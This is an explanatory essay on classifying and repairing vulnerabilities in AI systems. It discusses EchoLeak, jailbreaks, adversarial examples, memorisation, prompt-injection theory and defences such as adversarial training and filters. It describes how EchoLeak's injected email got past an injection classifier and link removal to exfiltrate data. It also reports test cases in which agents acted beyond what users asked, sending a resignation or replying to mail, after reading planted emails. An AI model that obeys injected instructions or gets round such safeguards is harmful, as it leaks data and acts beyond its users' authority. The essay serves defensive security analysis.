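Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions about a company's email and documents. It searches them for relevant passages and gives those to a language model with the user's question, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Security researchers at Aim Labs found that an outsider could use this to steal data, and called the flaw EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) published the details in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

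The attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to someone at the company. When Copilot later retrieves that email as background for an answer, the model reads the instructions and follows them. It then has both the attacker's instructions and the company's private material in its context. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, a short post on Ravia's article, Willison describes the usual way of getting data out after that. The model writes a link to the attacker's server with the stolen data in the web address, and the data goes to the attacker when the user clicks.

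EchoLeak didn't need the click. Microsoft also had defences against this kind of attack, and Reddy and Gujral explain in *EchoLeak* that the attacker had to chain together several bypasses, including one to evade a classifier meant to catch injected instructions and another to get past the removal of links.

In January 2025, Aim Labs contacted Microsoft about a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2025-32711 and a critical severity score. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported in June that there was no evidence of malicious use.

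Three of the four questions are easy to answer for CVE-2025-32711 in Microsoft Copilot. An outsider could obtain a company's internal data, which clearly violates a security policy. The attacker only needed to send an email. Microsoft could repair Copilot on its own, but that repair did not fix other vendors' products. Willison had seen simpler versions of the attack in a dozen products, and Ravia expected the technique to work on other chatbots and agents that retrieve documents. The technique is therefore a weakness class, and CVE-2025-32711 is a specific instance of it in Copilot.

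The version is less clear. Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers, as TechRadar's *Microsoft Copilot targeted in first “zero-click” attack on an AI agent* reported, so customers had no old release to look for and nothing to install. OpenAI's policy generally reserves identifiers for software that the company distributes. Under a policy like that, EchoLeak might well have had no identifier, even though it would have been just as specific a vulnerability.

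The Copilot flaw is specific even though a language model may still follow instructions in a document it reads. Microsoft didn't fix that underlying problem, which is a good reason to expect more flaws in Copilot. Ravia's team reported several attack chains to Microsoft under one name. If someone later gets data out by a route that the May patch didn't close, that flaw will need another fix and would get another identifier under the counting rules.

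It isn't obvious which weakness EchoLeak belongs to, either. Microsoft described it as "AI command injection". CWE-1427 seems to fit, but MITRE cautions that when the instructions come from a third party's document, the root cause may be a different weakness, such as trusting a source the product shouldn't have trusted.

The first question has a clearer answer for products that customers install. GCVE's *CWE-1426* reproduces the record for CVE-2025-31363, which affects certain versions of Mattermost, a workplace messaging program. Its AI plugin didn't restrict which internet domains the model could contact, so a logged-in user could use prompt injection to send out data that the victim had access to. A developer can restrict the domains without retraining the model or knowing much about how it works. GCVE also lists a case from August 2026 in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools before version 0.8.0,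 in which prompt injection bypassed the consent step for the shell tool, which runs commands on a computer.

A jailbreak that only yields forbidden text is different. Suppose an employee talks Copilot into writing something its developer trained it to refuse, and reads the result on his own screen. The product has a name and the input is within reach, but he has seen no document he wasn't already allowed to open, and nothing has left the company. He has broken only a rule about content. If he used the same words to make the model run commands on a server he had no right to control, he would break an ordinary security policy, and the first and third answers would stay the same.

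### A jailbreak that works on many models

Suppose a researcher finds a way of phrasing forbidden requests that works on chatbots from six companies. The best reason to call this a weakness class is that the chatbots may share no code or weights, in which case the common cause must lie in how developers train models to refuse. Six separate vulnerability identifiers would split up one discovery, and each company might just block the phrasing and close its own case. A single catalogue entry would direct attention to the cause, which designers of the next model could address.

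However, one company can stop the phrasing from working without helping the other five, which is a reason to give each company's chatbot its own entry. The CVE Program does this for two web browsers with the same kind of overflow. A customer of one company also needs to know whether its chatbot still has the problem, and can't learn that from an entry about chatbots in general.

The second argument is better as long as each company can make a separate repair. But if the original phrasing stops working and a slightly reworded version still works, an identifier for the original would track a sentence rather than a flaw in the product. A company would have to block a recognisable group of phrasings before anyone could say it had fixed a flaw.

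MITRE catalogues attack patterns separately, in CAPEC, and the phrasing itself fits best there. The weakness would be whatever makes the refusals fail, and the vulnerabilities would be the particular products in which the failure breaks a security policy. MITRE isn't consistent about the weakness. Under CWE-1039, it gives jailbreaks as an example and treats the term as another name for prompt injection, but under CWE-1427 it says a jailbreak may need a different entry. Until someone works out the cause, researchers can describe the attack and say which products it affects, but will struggle to name the weakness that connects them.

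### A broken content rule and nothing else

The case of the employee with his forbidden text is harder to classify, because the disagreement is over the second question. The CVE definition refers to harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and he has apparently harmed none of them.

If a pupil hides text in a shared document that makes a classmate's AI tutor display abuse, that is a failure of integrity in the ordinary sense, because one person has changed what the product tells another. This is true even though no data leaks and the tutor keeps running. The difficult case is when the attacker is also the user and any victim is outside the system.

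There is a reasonable case for calling even a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions a vulnerability. CERT/CC's definition requires only a broken security policy and doesn't mention confidentiality, integrity or availability. A developer that publishes a rule against weapons instructions and trains its model to refuse them has a fairly explicit policy. The refusal is a protection mechanism, and the jailbreak defeats it. MITRE also lists content policy beside security and privacy policy in CWE-1426. The consequences may be worse than those of many numbered bugs, since useful help with a weapon could do far more harm than the leak of a single home address.

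On the other hand, a rule doesn't become a security policy just because a company writes it down and enforces it by technical means. MITRE's tool for comparing CWE entries wasn't supposed to write about parrots, and a shop's chatbot isn't supposed to recommend a competitor. If breaking any such rule counted as a vulnerability, the term would cover any output a developer dislikes. Someone who jailbreaks such a tool gains no power over anyone else's data or machine, and an administrator who read the CVE record would have nothing on the network to protect.

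Both arguments rest on the same facts about the model, so further tests won't settle the matter. Severity is a poor tie-breaker too, because weapons instructions are dangerous for what people do with them, and a textbook that contained them would be dangerous without being vulnerable. The narrower reading therefore seems better for CVE identifiers. Most vendors appear to share it, since *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* found that 71% accepted prompt injection, far more than accepted jailbreaks. A developer can still choose the wider reading. Under rule 4.1.1, if the owner of a chatbot says that a jailbreak is a vulnerability in its product, other CNAs should agree, so the same jailbreak could have an identifier in one company's chatbot and none in another's.

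## Are some model behaviours limits of the technique rather than defects?

A vendor that receives a report about its model can also reply that the behaviour is a limit of the technique, like the range of a radio, rather than a defect. If attackers can fool every accurate image classifier, or get any language model to follow instructions in untrusted text, then the vendor has built the model as well as anyone could.

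Researchers have offered reasons to believe that adversarial examples, leakage of training data and prompt injection are limits of the technique rather than defects, but their results are too narrow to fully support the vendor's argument.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Ordinary training rewards a model for labelling pictures correctly by any means available. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial examples follow from this. A photograph of a dog shows ears and a tail, but it also contains faint patterns of pixel values that tend to occur with dogs and that people don't notice. A model labels more photographs correctly if it uses both kinds of feature. An attacker can then make the model label the dog a cat by changing the faint patterns to ones typical of cats, while leaving the ears and tail alone.

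They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture $x$ into a number. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if $y\,f(x)$ is positive on average. It is robust if it stays useful after an attacker makes the most damaging change $\delta$ from some permitted set $\Delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

The faint patterns are useful but not robust.

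To test whether the patterns carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered training pictures very slightly so that an ordinary model misread them, then relabelled each picture with the model's wrong answer. In one version, every picture in a class got the same wrong label, so all the dogs might be labelled "cat". To a person, every label was wrong. They trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, it got 43.7% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. If it had learned from features such as ears and tails, it would have called dogs cats and done worse than guessing.

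The model in this experiment learned real patterns in photographs. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, accepts that such patterns are useful for prediction and not just accidents of one training set. It also mentions an experiment in which people guessed a computer's labels for most of the adversarial images at rates well above chance, so the patterns may not be entirely invisible to people.

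None of this makes the behaviour unavoidable. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a model already hardened against attack. Ordinary training on that set produced a model that was accurate and much harder to fool. They acknowledge that adversarial examples can have other causes, since another researcher had constructed some that don't exploit useful patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) favours a rival explanation, in which they arise because networks represent more features than they have neurons.

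The experiments also cast doubt on CERT/CC's claim in VU#425163 that gradient descent causes the vulnerability. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the cause is the combination of the data and a loss that rewards only accuracy. Developers also use gradient descent to train hardened models, so an identifier for gradient descent would misidentify the cause.

### When no classifier can escape

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a result that applies to any classifier, however it is built. A picture with $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1 is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube, and a classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each label. In a cube with thousands of dimensions, nearly all the points in a region that fills no more than half the cube lie close to another region, so a small change to the picture can usually change its label.

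Take a class whose region fills at most half the cube. Let $U_c$ be the highest density that pictures of this class reach anywhere in the cube, where a perfectly even spread has density 1. The theorem concerns a random picture from the class. With probability at least

$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

the classifier either gets it wrong already or gives a different label to some point within distance $\epsilon$ of it. For an even spread and $\epsilon=1$, that is 99.97%. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, and opposite corners of its cube are about 55 apart, so a distance of 1 is tiny.

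The theorem assumes that the density has an upper limit and that the classifier labels every point. It does not cover a classifier that may answer "don't know", although an attacker could still alter pictures to make the classifier give that answer.

The density matters more. An even spread describes random static, but neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually resemble each other, so photographs occupy a minute part of the cube. If the pictures of one class evenly filled a smaller cube with sides half as long, $U_c$ would be $2^{3072}$, and the formula would guarantee nothing until $\epsilon$ reached about 18, a third of the full cube's diagonal and a change anyone would notice. The theorem also counts every change of label, even when the altered picture really shows something else.

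Shafahi and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 photographs with enlarged pictures of handwritten digits that had almost the same number of pixel values. The photographs were far easier to attack, which suggests that the variety of the pictures matters more than their size. They called the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable "ill-posed", because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured, and nobody knows the probability density of real photographs. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (2025) uses similar geometry to prove that adversarial examples exist for several kinds of network with random weights, but commercial products use trained networks. The maker of a road-sign reader can't tell from either result whether its own product faces an unavoidable limit.

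### Why accurate models memorise

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, similarly argues that a learning algorithm must memorise some training labels to get close to the best possible accuracy. A large collection of bird photographs includes common species from familiar angles and many unusual cases that appear only once. A model may recognise the next bird of a rare kind only if it has memorised the label of that single photograph. Some of the unusual cases will never recur, and memorising those doesn't improve accuracy. But the algorithm can't tell from one example whether a case will recur, so it must memorise them all.

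Feldman measures memorisation by training with and without the example:

$$\text{mem}=\Pr[\text{correct on } x_i\mid x_i \text{ in training}]-\Pr[\text{correct on } x_i\mid x_i \text{ left out}].$$

If a model labels a photograph correctly 95% of the time when it has trained on it and 10% of the time when it hasn't, the difference is 0.85, and Feldman would say that the model had memorised the label.

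Feldman works through a case with 50,000 kinds of picture and 50,000 training examples, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their kind. An algorithm that doesn't fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than that of the best possible algorithm, which would be around 15% with ten classes. The extra errors are mainly on rare groups. He also cites an experiment on photographs of house numbers, in which a form of training that prevents such memorisation lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.7%.

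Memorising a photograph's label is very different from reciting somebody's address, but later work shows that learners sometimes have to memorise more than labels. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) describes a proof that for some natural problems, every sufficiently accurate learner must store nearly everything about many of its examples, including irrelevant details. It also mentions a result that limits how broadly this finding can be read. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, proved that for several simple problems, the amount a learner must memorise shrinks as the number of examples grows.

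The evidence for language models is experimental. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) found that some memorisation was unavoidable at the point in training where the models had learned best. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far the theoretical results apply to typical datasets.

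These results concern what a model stores, but that data leaks only if someone can extract it. To assess unusual claims accurately, an insurer may well need a model that has memorised earlier ones, but it doesn't need to let the public query that model.

### One channel for instructions and data

The best-known statement of the argument as it applies to language models is *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). A programmer can prevent SQL injection by keeping data separate from commands, but a language model receives a single sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in it telling the model to approve the application, nothing in the model enforces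 a boundary between the system's instruction and the candidate's.

David C concludes that developers may never be able to mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. He calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he thinks that with a language model they can only reduce the risk and the damage. If the remaining risk is too high, a language model may not be suitable for the job.

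Two weeks later OpenAI agreed. Its *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes prompt injection as "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams and social engineering. Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. In one of OpenAI's tests, a planted email caused the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only wanted an out-of-office reply. OpenAI had just released a newly trained model and stronger safeguards in response to a class of attacks it had found internally. It evidently regards the general problem as permanent but still treats particular attacks as things to fix.

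In 2026 several researchers tried to replace "may never" with a proof. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model turns the word "write" into the same list of numbers whether the developer or a stranger typed it. Suppose someone tries to work out from the model's internal numbers which of the two a piece of text came from. If both are equally likely, even the best method errs with probability

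$$P_e=\tfrac12\,(1-\mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two sources produce identical patterns of numbers and 1 if the patterns never overlap. At 0.98 the method is wrong 1% of the time, and an attacker can keep trying until he hits such a case.

Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that the patterns overlap deeper in the network, where the numbers also reflect the surrounding text. Their theorem also concerns a particular property, that decisions such as whether to use a tool depend on what untrusted text means and not on how the attacker has encoded it. A model that obeyed all strangers, however they phrased their requests, would have that property but would be a poor defence against prompt injection.

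*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers software that rewrites prompts before the model receives them. If the software leaves safe prompts alone and treats similar prompts similarly, it must pass at least one borderline prompt unchanged. Under further mathematical conditions, some unsafe prompts remain unsafe after rewriting.

Both results apply to specific designs. Pant and colleagues exclude systems that process trusted and untrusted text separately, and systems in which a program outside the model decides which tools it may use. A vendor that chose neither design can't attribute the result to artificial intelligence in general.

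Separation may still not be enough. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) describe an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The dangerous part is the claim of approval, not an instruction. An assistant that believes all such claims will pay fraudulent refunds, but if it ignores them all it will refuse genuine ones. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without also blocking legitimate requests. Human clerks have the same difficulty, and solve it by checking with the head of department. The limit therefore applies to any system that acts on claims it can't verify, and a company can often provide a way to verify them.

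### Skyscrapers before aeroplanes

Even if a behaviour is unavoidable, it could still be a vulnerability. CERT/CC's definition does not require that a fix exist, and the CVE Program assigned MD5 a CVE identifier although the only remedy for its users was to stop using it. David C calls prompt injection a class of vulnerability in the same article in which he doubts that it will ever go away.

Pant and colleagues compare prompt injection with buffer overflows, which are possible because ordinary computers keep programs and data in the same memory. Computers have been designed this way for decades, and people still consider an overflow in a web server a vulnerability. The comparison is imperfect because a programmer can repair each overflow without changing the computer's design.

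An older argument from CERT/CC better explains why "inherent" and "vulnerable" are compatible. In his talk *Systemic Vulnerabilities*, Householder (2014) presented a mock security advisory for the Flatiron Building in New York, which was completed in 1902, a year before the first powered flight. The advisory warned that the building was vulnerable to "complete system destruction" by an airliner, described as 315,000 pounds of aluminium carrying 16,000 gallons of kerosene at 500 miles an hour. Householder asked when the builders should have added defences against airliners, and how harshly we should judge them for not doing so. His point was that a system can become vulnerable because the world around it changes, even if the system stays the same.

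Spring and colleagues later paraphrased Householder as saying that the vulnerability didn't exist until aeroplanes did, but his own slides are less definite. He gave the Flatiron the same basic severity score, 6.5 out of 10, in 1902, 1946 and 2001. After adjustments for factors such as whether a working attack existed, the scores ranged only from 7.6 to 7.9. These scores imply that the Flatiron was already vulnerable in 1902, before any aeroplane could hit it. The later paraphrase fits CERT/CC's definition better, because nobody could have used an airliner to violate any policy in 1902.

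On either reading, the building can't survive the impact because of a limit in how people build. That limit was the same in 1902 as in 2001, but who could take advantage of it had changed. Likewise, a language model that can't reliably tell instructions from data is harmless while it summarises a novel for a reader. Once a company connects it to an inbox and lets it send mail, a stranger can use the same limit to steal documents. A vendor's proof that the limit is inherent therefore doesn't settle whether there is a vulnerability, because that depends on both the model and its surroundings.

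The remedy can lie in the surroundings too. After 2001 airlines reinforced their cockpit doors, and nobody rebuilt the Flatiron.

### A label that covers everything

A good practical objection to calling such limits vulnerabilities is that a label that applies to every model doesn't distinguish safe uses from unsafe ones. Suppose a company runs 200 systems that contain a language model, and in ten of them the model reads text from outsiders and can act on it. The security team has time to examine 20. If all 200 carry the same label and the team picks at random, it should expect to find one of the ten. If only the systems with that dangerous combination carry the label, the team can examine all ten.

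This is a strong argument against attaching the label to the model, but the ten dangerous systems are still vulnerable. The label "limit of the technique" also covers all 200, so a vendor could use it to dismiss the ten along with the rest. OpenAI's comparison with scams shows the difference between a limit and a vulnerability. People will always send fraudulent emails, and hardly anyone would call that a vulnerability in email. But a bank that lets a clerk transfer any sum on the basis of one email has a vulnerability in its procedures.

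### Whose policy?

This is easy to say about the bank because everyone knows what its procedures should prevent. For a general-purpose model, someone first has to decide what it must not allow, and the theorems don't specify that. Shafahi and colleagues need a distance $\epsilon$, Ilyas and colleagues need a set of permitted changes $\Delta$, and Pant and colleagues need someone to decide when two texts have the same meaning "for the application under consideration".

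Spring and colleagues noticed the same gap in 2020. Researchers who attack models usually state a threat model, a description of what the attacker can do and wants to achieve. A threat model is part of a security policy but, in Spring and colleagues' view, far from a complete one. We can know that an attacker can shift a picture by $\epsilon$ without knowing whether the resulting error matters.

A product with one job, such as a door lock, usually comes with a policy, but a general-purpose model has no single job. Its developer supplies it to companies that build products, and their customers use those products for tasks that neither the developer nor the companies foresaw. The developer can forbid certain content but doesn't know whether a particular email should be sent. The company that builds an email assistant decides which mailboxes it can reach, and the user decides what it should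 do today. People who appear in the emails also have expectations, which nobody has asked them about.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested a case in which these policies can conflict. A user on the way to a meeting asks an assistant to summarise the emails about a legal review. One email says that company policy has already authorised the assistant to acknowledge receipt. Llama 3.3 70B sent a reply in 54% of such cases, and in about 50% when the email said only that an automated reply would be fine. The researchers counted these replies as failures because the user had asked only for a summary, but counted the same action as correct when the user had asked for replies.

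They take the user's request as the policy, which is sensible for a personal assistant. But their instructions also allowed the model to act on a company policy it could verify, and a real employer might have the policy the email describes. In that case, the employer would have permitted something the user didn't request. Whether the reply is a security failure depends on whose rule takes precedence, and measuring the model can't settle that.

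The company that deploys a model is usually in the best position to set the policy, because it chooses what the model can access and makes promises to its users. A coordinator such as CERT/CC can hold the company to those promises, but a coordinator that invented the policy would be deciding how other people may use their software. Even a careful company has to leave part of the policy to its users, who may barely specify it. OpenAI advises Atlas users against requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". If an assistant given that request follows instructions in a stranger's email, the user may call it an attack, but the assistant has arguably followed the only policy it was given.

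## What counts as a fix for a trained model?

A vendor can accept that its model has a vulnerability and still not know what to change. In ordinary software, developers begin a repair by finding the fault in the code, according to *Analysis and Remediation*, a page of CERT/CC's disclosure guide. The fix for a buffer overflow may be a single line that checks the length of the input. That line blocks every input that is too long, including those nobody has tried, and leaves the rest of the program unchanged.

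A classifier that misreads a stop sign with stickers on it has no single faulty line of code to correct. A very large number of parameters contribute to the wrong answer, and they also help the model read other signs correctly. The developer can usually retrain the model to read that sign, but can't easily tell whether other stickers would still cause the same error or what else the retraining changed.

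Ordinary fixes can have drawbacks too. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, give the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two hardware flaws whose fixes took a long time to arrive and slowed computers down. Security staff treat such cases as exceptions, but Lohn and Hoffman expected them to be normal for machine learning.

### Between remediation and mitigation

CERT/CC uses the US Department of Defense's definitions, in which remediation eliminates a vulnerability, while mitigation decreases its impact "without reducing or eliminating the vulnerability". CERT/CC prefers a full fix in nearly all cases and regards mitigation advice as a temporary solution at best. Lohn and Hoffman argue that machine learning reverses this priority because a patch may never come.

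Taken literally, the definitions of remediation and mitigation leave out a very common case. If a developer trains a new model that attackers can fool half as often, the vulnerability is smaller but still there, so the repair is neither. Spring and colleagues define a fix as removing the vulnerable code, but a developer who replaces a model removes all the old parameters, and the new ones may have the same flaw. A better test is whether the attack is still possible. If it is possible but harder, the repair is a mitigation, even if the vendor ships it as a new version.

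The answer also depends on where the vulnerability is. EchoLeak was a flaw in Copilot that let an attacker steal a company's data by sending an email containing instructions. Microsoft's repair remediated that flaw, but at most mitigated the underlying tendency of language models to follow strangers' instructions.

| Repair | What changes | In the SEI's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on corrected data | All the parameters | Remediation, if the bad data caused the flaw |
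| Adversarial training | All the parameters | Mitigation |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all parameters, usually slightly | Usually mitigation |
| Unlearning | Some or all parameters | Remediation, if the data's influence is really gone |
| Differential privacy | The training procedure | Mitigation, with a provable limit |
| Input and output filters | Software around the model | Mitigation |
| Narrower permissions | What the model can reach or do | Remediation for some product flaws, mitigation for the model |
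| Changed surroundings | Sensors, procedures and people | Usually mitigation |
| Withdrawal | The system goes out of use | Remediation |

### Retraining, fine-tuning and unlearning

Retraining comes closest to a code patch when an attacker has planted a backdoor by poisoning the training data and the developer can find the poisoned examples, because the developer can then remove the cause. If the developer misses some of the examples, the backdoor may remain.

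Retraining a large model can be too expensive. Lohn and Hoffman report that OpenAI noticed a bug affecting its language model GPT-3 but decided it wasn't critical enough to justify correcting the data and retraining, at an estimated cost of $4.6 million. A software vendor may also postpone a patch because of its cost, but it rarely has to rebuild the whole product to correct one mistake.

Fine-tuning is cheaper than retraining from scratch because the developer starts from the existing parameters and continues training on a much smaller set of examples, such as requests that the model should have refused, paired with refusals. The model learns to respond differently to similar requests, but it may still contain the information it now withholds. If so, a request that differs enough from the examples can still obtain that information.

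Unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular training data. Suppose a customer asks the insurer from the earlier example to remove her claims letters from its assistant. The certain way is to retrain the assistant without them. The insurer can reduce the work by dividing the letters into 20 parts in advance, training a separate model on each, and combining their answers. It then has to retrain only the model trained on her letters, which takes about a twentieth of the work. The disadvantage is that each model learns from much less data.

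Other methods adjust the finished model until it no longer reproduces the letters. They are faster, but a model that doesn't reproduce a letter when prompted may still be influenced by it. The insurer could check by comparing the adjusted model with one trained without the letters, but it would then have to pay for the retraining it was trying to avoid.

### Adversarial training, measured

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct answers to the altered inputs. In the notation of VU#425163, the aim changes from a low average loss to a low average worst-case loss:

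$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f(\theta,x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part searches a permitted set $\Delta$ for the change $\delta$ that does the most damage. The outer part adjusts the parameters so that even this change does little damage. If the search takes ten steps, each with its own gradient calculation, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

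In 2020 CERT/CC called this the only well-tested defence for a model that must face adversarial input. Results have improved since then. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended image classifiers with a standard set of automated attacks. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, or about 3% of its range. As of April 2026, the leading model got 93.68% of unaltered photographs right and 73.71% under attack. A model with ordinary training got 94.78% of unaltered photographs right and 0% under attack.

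The leading model dates from 2024, and its developers used 300 million additional synthetic images. The best entry from 2020 reached 65.87% accuracy under attack, and a well-known one from 2018 reached 44.04%. This is progress, but attackers can still make the leading model misclassify about 26 photographs in 100, compared with six without an attack. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best model on RobustBench is 75.22% accurate without an attack and 42.66% accurate under one.

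The leaderboard comparison also understates the loss of accuracy, which it puts at one percentage point, because its ordinary model is not a strong one. *VanillaBench* (2026) uses a reference model that gets 99.44% of CIFAR-10 photographs right. The leading defended model makes about eleven times as many mistakes as that model on unaltered pictures. Some of the difference comes from the design of the networks, but *VanillaBench* also compared models of the same design and still found a substantial loss of accuracy.

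The loss matters more on ImageNet, a much larger collection of more varied photographs. The defended models in *VanillaBench* got 50% to 84% of unaltered ImageNet pictures right, compared with 93.58% for the reference model. Under attack they got 26% to 64% right, although the attacker was allowed to make changes only half as large as on CIFAR-10. A company whose product rarely meets an attacker could reasonably decide that the repair does more harm than the flaw.

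Even a perfect model would not score 100% on these tests. Bartoldson et al., in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained the leading CIFAR-10 model and predicted that accuracy under attack would eventually plateau near 90% as models and data grew. They estimated from a small study that human accuracy would also level off near 90%, because some attacks alter a picture so much that its original label no longer fits. This fault in the test partly explains the ten points above 90%, but not the gap between 74% and 90%.

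These figures do not cover attacks that use a printed T-shirt or a sticker on the road, because the tests permit only small changes to each colour value. Lohn and Hoffman also describe early evidence that protecting a model against one attack can make another easier. In their example, a defence makes it harder to hide a tank in an image but easier to make one appear where there is none.

### A limit on what one record can reveal

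Differential privacy is unusual among these repairs because the developer can prove how much protection it gives. Take two sets of training data, $D$ and $D'$, that are identical except for one person's record. A training procedure $M$ has $\varepsilon$-differential privacy if, for every set $S$ of models that it might produce,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S].$$

Training leads to nearly the same range of models whether or not a person's record is in the data. Procedures for neural networks usually allow a small additional probability that this guarantee fails.

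Under differential privacy, an attacker who starts out 50% certain that a record was in the training data can become at most $e^{\varepsilon}/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$ certain after studying the model. That limit is 73% with $\varepsilon=1$ but 99.97% with $\varepsilon=8$, so a vendor that promises "differential privacy" without stating $\varepsilon$ has promised very little. The developer also has to train the model with noise from the start, or retrain it, and the model may lose accuracy, mainly on unusual cases like those in Feldman's work on memorisation.

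The guarantee covers a single record, but the fact a person wants to protect may appear in many. If a patient's diagnosis appears in 50 letters and the insurer treats each letter as a separate record, the limit for all 50 is $50\varepsilon$, which may give no protection. To protect the diagnosis, the insurer would have to treat everything about one patient as a single record.

### Filters, permissions and withdrawal

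A filter checks a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. Filters range from a list of forbidden words to a second model trained to recognise dangerous requests and answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters of the second kind on a version of the company's Claude model, using 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts. The filters reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They increased wrongful refusals in a sample of real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, a difference small enough to be chance, and required 23.7% more computing.

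That is a large improvement for a small increase in refusals, though 0.38 points would still mean 3,800 extra refusals in a million conversations. Filtering is clearly a mitigation rather than a fix, because an attacker can keep trying. If 4.4% of prompts succeed and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has a 59% chance of at least one success. Filters therefore help most when the vendor also notices repeated attempts and suspends the account.

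Security staff already use similar measures for ordinary software. Spring and colleagues mention SMB, a file-sharing protocol that administrators should expose only to a trusted local network. The weakness in the service remains, but fewer people can reach it. In 2020, Spring and colleagues knew of no public discussion of how to similarly isolate a learning algorithm from attackers.

Narrower permissions can fix a vulnerability in a language-model product without retraining the model. An email assistant that can read messages but can't send them won't forward them to a stranger, whatever an incoming message tells it to do. This removes that particular vulnerability completely, but the user loses automatic replies, and an attacker may still be able to make the assistant give a false summary. The permissions also have to cover less obvious ways to send data out, such as the web links in EchoLeak.

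Operators can also change the system around the model. One proposal is to add infrared sensors to security cameras so that a printed shirt no longer hides its wearer. Lohn and Hoffman suggest independent or redundant sensors, and ways of collecting data that make tampering harder. For example, a car could compare its camera images with a map of known stop signs. An attacker would then have to defeat both, but the map wouldn't help with a temporary sign at roadworks.

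The surest fix is to withdraw the model. An organisation can always do this, but it loses everything useful the system did. It can also withdraw the model from only one job, such as controlling access to an office.

Vendors control training and most filters, while the people who run a system control many of the other fixes. Lohn and Hoffman therefore expected responsibility to move from vendors towards users and their security teams. A large company may manage this, but someone who buys a door lock that uses a neural network can't be expected to assess the network.

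### Confirming that a fix works

A programmer who fixes a buffer overflow can often explain why no overlong input will get through. Other routes to the same faulty code may exist, and CERT/CC advises developers to look for them before settling on a fix, but developers can at least read the code. To test a fix to a trained model, they mostly have to attack the model and count how many attacks succeed.

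Suppose testers try $n$ independent attacks on a repaired model and all of them fail. If each attack had a chance $p$ of success, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that would still produce it at least 5% of the time is

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If testers make 300 attempts and all fail, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one attempt in a million succeeds, testers would need about three million failures in a row.

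The real position is worse because the calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that attackers will try the same kinds of input as the testers. Three hundred rewordings of one jailbreak aren't independent, and attackers look for inputs that the testers didn't think of. Adaptive testing, in which the tester knows the defence and designs the attack around it, has defeated many published defences. A measured success rate therefore applies only to the attacks tested and doesn't limit how often new attacks may succeed.

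RobustBench allows for this by listing both a model's accuracy under its standard attacks and the lowest accuracy anyone has obtained. One model reached 75.28% under the standard attacks for CIFAR-10, which would have put it first. A stronger test lowered its accuracy to 73.10%, and it ranks second.

Outsiders usually know even less, as with Apple's repair of Face ID. Some models also adapt to each user. Lohn and Hoffman point out that face recognition may then have a flaw on one person's phone but not on another's, so a vendor that has tested the original model hasn't tested the adapted versions its customers use.

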